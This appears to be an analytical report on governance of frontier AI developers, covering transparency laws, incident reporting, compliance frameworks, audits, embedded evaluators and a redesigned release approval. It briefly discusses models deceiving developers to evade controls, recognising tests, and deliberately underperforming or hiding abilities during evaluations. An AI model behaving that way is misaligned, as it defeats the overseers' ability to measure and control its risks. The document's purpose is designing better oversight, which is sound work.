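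A company can also weaken a promise after making it. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. According to Wu (2025) in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, Anthropic wrote that the law would keep companies' transparency commitments from being "abandoned quietly". Companies can still abandon these commitments openly, and the law sets no standard for a good justification. The requirement is nonetheless an improvement, because Google DeepMind and xAI loosened their frameworks in 2025 without explaining why, and a similar change today would need an explanation that critics could examine.

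The European code also contains a promise close to the one Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026. Signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. Each company writes its own test for acceptable risk but must justify it to the AI Office. The code could bring back the pressure Karnofsky felt to find models safe enough, because a company that admits the risk is too high and carries on could be fined.

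### What a company must report

The deadlines for reporting incidents would probably not have applied to most of the failures that came to light in 2026. In the American laws, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage
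- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe

Nobody is known to have died or been injured because of Anthropic's missing filters, the breach of the Australian Medicare portal or the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Late in the bill's passage, California legislators narrowed some of its incident categories to cover only incidents that caused actual harm. Because catastrophes are rare, most of the useful evidence about them comes from near misses, which the narrower categories exclude.

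The European code is broader. It requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and to include any related pattern they have noticed, such as data on near misses. It might have covered something like the Medicare breach if the victim had been European.

Every deadline starts when the company finds out about an incident, so a 15-day limit would not have shortened the seven months Anthropic took to discover its model's January break-in. A company that fears penalties may prefer not to look. New York partly addresses this by starting its 72 hours when the company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief". The company can't wait for a long investigation to end, but the clock still doesn't start until it has those facts. The European code addresses the problem more directly by requiring companies to monitor their models after release and give outside evaluators free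 access to them. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

The AI laws penalize companies for missed reports but not for needless ones, as in Takáts's model of banks. Many needless incident reports seem unlikely in the United States, though, because the definition of an incident is so narrow. Routine reports are more likely to become defensive. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. A company may write more frankly if rivals and opposing lawyers can't read its summaries, but the exemption also keeps outsiders from checking whether it submits the same text each time.

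European officials will be better able to check what companies report. A signatory's report on a model must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The signatory must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for proceeding would no longer be valid. A company writing only to defend itself would leave those conditions out, because critics could learn from them in advance what would prove the company wrong.

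### One document for the law and another for everything else

In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, though it could have named its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework the law requires. Anthropic had endorsed the law, praising it for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. It is both OpenAI's Californian framework and the public summary of its European one. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

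Gallagher considers Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its main policy, with risk levels but no safeguards that the company must apply when a model reaches them. Anthropic's detailed promises are therefore in the main policy, which it can break without a penalty, rather than in the enforceable document. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained in October 2026 that the legal document has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied at length, arguing, in Mowshowitz's summary, that Anthropic needs flexibility.

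That defence has some merit. If missing a goal in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap violated state law, the company's lawyers would want it to set only goals it was sure to reach. Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its biological filters in a Risk Report it wrote under the voluntary policy, eight months after separating the two documents.

That disclosure doesn't prove the separation helped. GovAI's researchers noted that Risk Reports contain roughly what California and the EU expect companies to report, so Anthropic would have had to prepare much of the material anyway. The separation also had less to do with the end of the promise to pause than the timing suggests. SB 53 would have let Anthropic drop the promise from a statutory framework too, as long as it published its reasons, which it did.

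A separate legal document probably makes it safer for a company to report failures and set difficult goals in its main policy, but also makes the promises in that policy optional. The company could keep at least some of those promises binding by putting them in the legal document. For example, if Anthropic means to keep its existing biological protections, it could commit to them there without giving up any flexibility it intends to use.

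The voluntary documents also carry some legal risk. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, including statements made outside the statutory framework. A false statement in a Risk Report could therefore lead to a penalty, though a sincere promise that the company later broke probably could not. An attorney general might also argue that the main policy is itself a statutory framework, since the law defines one simply as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

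### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity, in February 2026. The Midas Project complained that the Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against misalignment for this class, and that OpenAI had not fully put them in place. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

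OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The reply shows how useful unclear wording can be to a company, even if OpenAI was describing its original intention honestly. The reply also makes the safeguard depend on a finding that OpenAI could not reliably make. SB 53 was already in force when the model came out, but an attorney general would first have to establish which document was OpenAI's legal framework, since the company did not announce its separate one until May. The law's good-faith exception might then protect the sentence about activating safeguards, if OpenAI had reasonably believed it. The exception covers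 only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework.

Gallagher describes similar disputes at two other companies. Google's framework calls for new tests when an update materially increases performance. After a February 2026 update, Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

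xAI had set a clear numerical limit in August 2025. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. Even an exact number did little in this case, because xAI also decided which models it covered.

These accounts of the companies' replies come from the Midas Project, a critic that campaigns for stricter rules. But in all three cases the most important facts are public, and the disagreement is about whether a rule applied, which each company decided for itself before release.

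### When a procedure becomes a defence

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law at Berkeley, found that judges can come to accept an organisation's own procedures as proof that it obeyed the law. American civil-rights laws banned discrimination at work without spelling out what employers had to do. Employers responded with equal-opportunity policies, complaint procedures and compliance offices. Personnel managers and lawyers began to equate these measures with compliance, and judges gradually did too.

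*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined about a thousand federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to count such procedures in an employer's favour without asking whether they worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the person suing had little power, or when the case depended on something about the organisation that a judge could not observe directly.

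Conditions in AI safety are similar to those in discrimination law, although the fields are far apart and courts have hardly begun to consider AI frameworks. The laws leave developers to decide what an adequate framework is, and a judge can't observe whether a model is safe. Illinois's audits may seem to give judges a way to tell. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes audits of compliance with the act and of the developer's internal controls. The auditor can have no financial stake in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are good protection against a dishonest audit, but an honest auditor could still find a company fully compliant when it had promised very little. For that reason, Gallagher expects Anthropic's compliance framework to pass.

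Another Illinois bill would write Edelman's finding into law. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would free a developer from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people or more, or cause at least $1 billion in damage, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, followed the protocol, and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A careless company that met these conditions would be protected. The protocol need only include an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do when a model reaches a threshold. In the earlier model, paperwork that is this effective at protecting a company from liability leaves it little financial reason to pay for a safeguard that works.

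The European code states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the AI Act. But a signatory can satisfy the code's rule on assigning responsibility largely by appointing the right committees and officers, and the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about documents. They argue that the same thorough records can lower responsible developers' liability and let outsiders oversee them. Part of their case is that American courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1932, for example, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio receiver, although few tugboats carried one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo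 it could save.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on research into nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers. They found that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. But records can also hide a danger. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear industry had formal compliance procedures and still practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues therefore want developers to record how they dealt with specific problems and why they accepted particular trade-offs.

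Edelman would have agreed with Kierans and colleagues that documents protect companies. They differ on whether a court can tell a careful company's documents from a careless company's. The tugboat case was easy to judge because anyone could see that the radio was missing and look up its price. A judge deciding whether a filter was strong enough, or whether a model was likely to deceive its testers, will depend on experts, and many of the best-informed experts work for the developers. Kierans and colleagues are probably right about records that an independent engineer could use to repeat a test, but Edelman's finding applies better to records that show only that a committee met.

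### What shareholders can sue over

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share sale in October 2026. Mowshowitz remarked that the document "repeats a lot". Prospectuses usually do, because American law makes a company liable to investors for a materially misleading prospectus even if the mistake was honest. The safest course is to warn of every danger, often more than once, without saying which ones the company thinks likely. A warning about catastrophic AI in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what the company's executives believe.

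To win a claim over statements outside a prospectus, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Courts tend to dismiss claims about general assurances, such as "we take safety seriously", because no sensible investor would rely on them. Companies are also usually not liable for staying silent, unless they had a duty to speak. They face the greatest legal risk when they make a specific statement that leaves out something important.

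Anthropic's shares were not yet on sale to the public in August, when it wrote about how far AI had sped up its research and left out the uncertainty. If it did the same now and the share price later fell on the news, a shareholder's lawyer could call the sentence a half-truth. That risk might lead Anthropic to publish the caveat or to delete the sentence.

Shareholder suits could influence companies far more than the state AI laws do. If a developer is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price costs investors $10 billion, ten thousand times California's maximum fine for a violation. Fear of such suits won't necessarily keep developers quiet. The companies in the accounting studies that faced more class actions after a candid warning could have said nothing, but AI developers are losing that choice. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments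 with every major new model, so they can no longer avoid a half-truth by publishing nothing. They can still be vague, and neither the state laws nor the threat of a shareholder suit does much to prevent that.

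## Design choices that tie procedures to lower catastrophic risk

Even under the new laws, companies design most of their own safety procedures. A procedure can require the company to act on certain findings, or it can merely produce a tidy record whatever staff find. Researchers have tested several of the design details that distinguish these two kinds of procedure, mostly in other fields.

### Thresholds and the people who judge them

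A threshold does more to lower catastrophic risk when the company writes down a measurable trigger before testing, lets people who have nothing to lose from a positive finding decide whether the model has crossed it, and specifies a response that it can carry out. When the threshold is vague and the executives who want to sell the model make that decision after seeing the results, they can defend either answer, which protects the company best.

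An example with invented numbers shows why it matters who judges whether a model is safe to release. Suppose that holding a model back costs $1 billion. If the model is dangerous, releasing it would cost the company $2 billion on average and society $100 billion. A company that counted only its own losses would hold the model back if the chance of danger was above 50% (0.5 × $2 billion = $1 billion). For society, the break-even point is 1% (0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion). At a 20% chance, an executive could sincerely feel that the evidence was too weak to justify a delay. Assessors whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch have less reason to feel that way, and the board can tell them to count society's losses.

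The best evidence for having risks judged by people who don't bear the cost of an unfavorable finding comes from an experiment on factory audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which took place in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less.

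The reform changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of the payment from that of the second readings. It also concerned something a second technician could measure, whereas METR found that much of the evidence on how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations. An independent judge would still face that difficulty, but independence matters for judgement calls too. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the investigating board recommended that NASA create an engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedules or costs, to control technical requirements and any waivers of them.

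A company's own leaders sometimes make findings that are inconvenient for the company. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Independent assessors may declare every threshold crossed if they face no penalty for false alarms, much as the banks in Takáts's model report every transfer. The board therefore has to judge assessors on both false alarms and missed crossings.

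Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. According to its policy, it stopped because predefined tests may miss new risks or prove too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is a good argument against fixing a test for years but a weaker one against fixing it for a single release, since the company could choose its best current test a few weeks ahead and save any improvements for the next model.

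The response also has to be feasible, because staff who can't implement the safeguards a threshold requires will be under pressure to find that a model is below it. Anthropic's policy suggests one way to reduce that pressure. It says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, to its threshold for automated research. If the first finding required only tighter access controls, and the next a limited release, no single finding would have consequences serious enough for staff to fear making it.

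Goals meant to be "ambitious but achievable" can end up being ones the company has nearly met already. Measurable triggers can also fail if engineers learn which test counts and train the model to do badly on it without removing the underlying ability. Outside assessors could guard against both problems by keeping some test questions secret and by asking, before the company adopts a goal, what the company would achieve without it.

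### Documents that later events can contradict

A document written mainly to protect its author from blame can list every risk without making any predictions. In September 2026, Amodei acknowledged the limits of Anthropic's long reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlighted this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* because a long report can still be incomplete.

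Dated predictions make a company easier to hold to account. A company could state the probability that outsiders will get past its filters within six months, or that its monitors will miss more than a given share of staged attacks. It could also predict how many past incidents will be discovered only after the report is published, which would test whether it knows how many incidents it is missing.

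The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which is

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A company that gives its filters a 90% chance of holding scores 0.01 if they hold and 0.81 if they fail. Suppose its engineers privately think the chance is 70%. Publishing 90% would then earn an average score of 0.25 (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81), no better than shrugging and saying 50%. Publishing 70% would earn 0.21. On average, the company gets its best score by writing what its engineers believe.

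Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks comes closest to a scored prediction, because it had a target date and a standard to beat. According to its Roadmap updates, the company compared its automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. But nobody can score the "moderate confidence" it had stated, because that might mean 55% or 80%. The goal also tested whether the company could finish a project, not whether it estimates danger well.

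A company could get excellent forecasting scores by predicting only near-certain events. It could also report few incidents by not looking for them. Outsiders can reduce both problems by choosing the forecasting questions, comparing the company's scores with those of a simple guess, and doing some of the searching for incidents.

Documents about safeguards need a different check. The contractors who worked without Anthropic's biological filters used a route that nobody had listed as a risk, so more tests of known routes might not have helped. A company can instead compare the number of requests its models answer with the number its filters examine. If the models answered 10 million and the filters examined 9.9 million, 100,000 bypassed the filters, and engineers can look for the route even if nobody suspected it existed. They can also test every known route by sending harmless requests that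 the filters should block and checking that the filters block and record each one.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends this sort of testing in live systems, including checks that the logs capture the relevant exchanges. The testing would become an empty routine if the two totals never quite matched and staff got used to ignoring the difference, or if engineers always sent the same test requests and tuned the filter to recognise them.

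### When having to justify a decision improves it

Most of these procedures rely on people thinking more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability has this effect only under particular conditions.

In one of Tetlock's experiments, people wrote down their thoughts on controversial political issues. Some expected to explain their views to a stranger. Those who knew the stranger's politics tended to shift their views towards the stranger's, while those who didn't thought in more complex ways and considered more objections. In another experiment, people read the evidence in a murder case. Normally, whatever they read first influenced them too much. Telling them before they started that they would have to justify their verdict removed this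 bias, but telling them afterwards did not.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before forming an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached their judgement than with the particular result. People should also accept that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask. Those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending the decision. Accountability can even make judgement worse, for instance when people give weight to irrelevant details so that nobody can accuse them of overlooking anything.

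Unlike the people in the favourable experiments, an executive who signs a Risk Report often does so after the company has invested heavily in the model, and knows roughly what the board, the shareholders and the critics want to hear. Before testing begins, the company could tell the executive that an expert will ask how the decision was made, and that outsiders will choose this expert later from a panel. The executive then couldn't prepare an answer to suit the expert's opinions.

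The experiments support asking people how they reached a judgement, but offer little support for using a checklist to confirm that they completed each step. A reviewer with a checklist already knows what answer to expect, so the person under review can prepare it.

Later work complicated the advice to focus on process. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their results, their methods, or both. Those who answered for their results became more accurate than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge, and those who answered for both had some of each advantage.

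The forecasters regularly learned whether their predictions were right, which people who forecast catastrophes almost never do. A sensible compromise is to score AI developers' staff on predictions that resolve within months and question them about their reasoning on the rest. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to chief executives, because many of the earlier experiments used students working on short tasks, and none of the participants risked losing a company.

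### Sign-offs that somebody can refuse

A sign-off best protects signers from blame when everyone signs the same document and it leaves out disagreements, because no one person is then responsible for the mistake. The space shuttle Challenger launched in cold weather in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died. The night before, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had advised against launching in such cold. Their managers overruled them and recommended that NASA launch. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected.

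A procedure for recording dissent would have shown those officials the engineers' objection in the engineers' own words. They might have launched anyway, and we can't tell from a single accident how often such a record changes a decision. But the procedure would at least have forced somebody to explain why they thought the engineers were wrong. Anthropic already sends colleagues' criticism of a draft Risk Report to the two executives who approve it. Under the policy, the board and the Trust receive the same criticism, but ordinarily only after the approval, when they are more likely to be reviewing a decision than making one.

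Staff may come to fill in the dissent section with "none", or with a standard paragraph of doubts that protects them if something goes wrong. The approver can discourage both by answering each objection in writing and asking the person who raised it what evidence would settle it.

Some companies appoint one person to argue the opposing case, so that objecting is part of a job and isn't seen as disloyal. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that groups produced more and better ideas when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed than when they faced someone playing the part. A company should therefore choose a challenger who has doubts about the model in question, and give that person staff, time and access to the evidence. If the same person objects to every release, colleagues will soon stop taking the objections seriously.

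A challenger who can only raise objections may still be overruled to meet a launch date. The power to stop a release would make objections harder to ignore, and a time limit makes that power less dangerous to grant. For example, the challenger might be able to impose a two-week hold that only the board could lift. Executives would have an incentive to deal with serious doubts early, and a mistaken objection would delay the release by two weeks at most. The power becomes a formality if nobody dares to use it, so the board should ask about holds that people considered and decided against.

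Anthropic's leaders have shown that they can pause releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. But the chief executive announced that pause, so it doesn't show what would happen if a subordinate wanted to stop and the chief executive didn't. Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree about a Risk Report.

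### Checking that a procedure was followed, and checking that it works

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish two kinds of outside review: compliance reviews, which assess whether a company followed its framework, and adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it can control the risk. If a company promises to test its filters by attacking them every three months, a compliance reviewer checks that the tests happened on schedule, and an adequacy reviewer checks whether the attackers were skilled.

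Homewood and colleagues describe several versions of the compliance review. The most minimal is close to pure secondary risk management: a large accounting firm looks at the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but does not hold any release until the result is known. In the most comprehensive, technical experts join the accountants and examine the company's systems as well as its documents. They turn each promise into a specific control that they can test. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas.

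Research has found that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that some tell auditors about problems they have kept from senior managers. However, employees may also censor themselves, and reviewers may leak secrets. One study found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

Gomez and colleagues propose a permanent internal audit team under a chief audit executive, who would report to the board. The team could call in outside specialists and would examine three layers:

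- the model, including whether tests of its dangerous abilities are valid
- the systems around it, such as logging, access controls and the protection of its weights
- the company's governance, including who can delay a release or override a refusal

Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks and versions keep appearing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers issue a major model about every 110 days, so a company that audited its models once a year could release three major models between audits. Findings about governance last longer and cost less to produce, but they are weaker evidence of whether the safeguards work. Internal auditors may see more than outsiders, though they depend on the company for their jobs.

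*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test a model from outside for a few weeks or months, and take most of the company's statements on trust | Differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
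| 2. Moderate | Spend months rerunning some of the company's tests, reading logs and decision records, and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Work with the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Verify continuously, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

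They recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for that work. Even so, the second level is cheap for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and it is the lowest level at which an auditor could expect to catch a company choosing its most flattering test results.

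A higher level makes an auditor harder to fool, but it doesn't mean the company is safer, because an auditor could be almost certain that a company had followed a lax rule. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to choose their own measures and to compare companies with industry best practice as well as with their own promises. They also worry about audits becoming a "checkbox exercise". Their remedies include a public body to oversee auditors, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and findings that expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

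### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a model mainly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious damage while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk depends on the controls around a model, such as whether monitors cover everywhere it runs. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

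In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 18 September. Evaluators from Accenture, led by its specialist AI business, Faculty, will have access comparable to an employee's. They are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for blind spots. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. A METR team followed in October, and Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio.

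This resembles a factory inspection much more than a yearly document check does, because the evaluators can see what people do when nobody is preparing a report. How much it lowers the risk will depend on three details.

One design choice is who pays the evaluator. Anthropic is paying Accenture, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The Gujarat experiment suggests that Anthropic was right. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers of its new evaluation business may feel less secure.

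Anthropic can still require METR to redact some findings before publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Repeatable tests are especially valuable when others can't see the evidence behind a conclusion.

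The most important detail is how a developer responds to a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings carry little weight in decisions, and proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the warning applies whoever does the evaluation. In Anthropic's formal external reviews, reviewers receive a Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers the report and may later require this, but for now a reviewer's objection could arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

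Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may come to think like them. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would remove people who had learned where to look for problems. Amodei has proposed that legislation on advanced AI include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law would at least prevent a company from ending the evaluators' access after an unwelcome report.

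### Honest mistakes and negligence

More checks can bring back the problem Power described, in which people spend their effort on avoiding blame for breaking rules. Power wanted organisations to be able to notice how their control systems affected people, and to challenge those systems. A board could ask each year which steps had changed a decision or uncovered a problem, and which had only produced paperwork. Some steps guard against events too rare to have happened yet, so the board would have to test those steps with staged failures before dropping any of them.

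Power also wanted workplaces where people could admit errors without blame, and organisations that experimented instead of just complying. He suggested using imagined scenarios to prompt thought about alternatives, not as predictions. Beyond the organisation, he asked for "safe havens" for professional judgement, where the public would accept that a reasonable decision can turn out badly, so experts could give opinions without surrounding them with disclaimers. He admitted that these ideas might seem idealistic and were underdeveloped.

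One objection is that such protection would shelter negligence, because a developer could call every failure an honest mistake and only the developer would have the evidence to show otherwise. Power replied that safe havens would not free professionals from accountability and that "outright rogues" would still have to be dealt with. But most negligent people aren't rogues, and an engineer who never checks a setting may be sincere.

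American pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a confidential system that NASA runs. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. An AI developer could similarly promise not to punish staff who quickly report their own errors, while still disciplining those who hide an error or ignore a known warning. In March 2026, Anthropic published a policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which makes it easier to raise a doubt without accusing anyone.

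The effect of protection also depends on who receives it. An engineer who fears dismissal may hide a fault, so protection from dismissal can help reveal it. But protecting the company from paying for the harm would remove one of its reasons to fix the fault. A no-blame policy for employees is therefore compatible with full liability for their employer. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend legal protection for outside auditors' good-faith work, but only if the protection leaves no gap in liability and the auditors follow established good practice.

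### A release approval, redesigned

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten weeks. Under a typical procedure, specialists test the model and write an assessment, colleagues criticise the assessment, two executives decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the board finds out afterwards. The procedure doesn't require the developer to change its plan in response to any particular result.

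In the redesigned version, the board starts by choosing the triggers. In one test, 20 people with basic scientific training use the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for a difficult step in making a biological weapon. Earlier trials suggest that 15% would succeed without the model. The board must decide how many successes should count as a warning, knowing that results will sometimes be misleading by chance.

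| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm, if the model gives no help | Chance of missing the danger, if the model raises the success rate to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more successes | 17% | 5% |
| 6 or more successes | 7% | 13% |

A threshold of five or six successful people is defensible beforehand. But if the board waited to choose until five people had succeeded, anyone with a launch date to meet would have a reason to favor six. The board therefore writes down its choice in advance, and it chooses five because a missed danger is far worse than a few weeks' delay.

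The developer also appoints assessors whose bonuses don't depend on the launch, and a challenger who has expressed doubts about the model. The assessors record their predictions. Outside evaluators then rerun some of the tests, attack the filters and compare the number of requests the model has answered with the number the filters have examined. The executives and the board receive the assessors' findings, the challenger's case and any dissent together, as originally written.

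| Result | Typical approval | Redesigned approval |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the 20 people succeed | Executives discuss whether this is "significant" help | The company extends its biological filters before release |
| Outside attackers get past the filters in 15 hours, when the board required 40 | The report lists it as a limitation | Only vetted users get the model until the filters pass |
| The filters examined 1% fewer requests than the model answered | Nobody has counted | The release waits until engineers find the missing route |
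| The challenger thinks the model is hiding its abilities, and the executives disagree | The board reads about it after the approval | The release stops for up to two weeks while the board decides |
| The model passes every test and nobody objects | Release | Release on the planned date |

The last row also matters, because teams will cooperate more readily with a procedure that approves safe models on time. The developer would also need a similar approval before its own staff use the model widely, since some of the danger arises before release. Anthropic's August Risk Report already describes a review before internal use.

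The redesign depends on good tests. A model that recognised the trial could deliberately give poor help, and four failures to trip the trigger would then be very weak evidence. The developer could also rewrite the triggers between releases, so the board should apply any change only to later models and publish the reason. Ten weeks is a long time for a company that releases a major model every 110 days, although much of the preparation can happen during training.

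Six months after the release, the outside evaluators score the predictions. If the assessors expected expert attackers to need 60 hours and the first one needed 20, the board learns that its 40-hour requirement rested on a bad estimate. It can then order stronger filters for the model already in use and raise the requirement for the next model.
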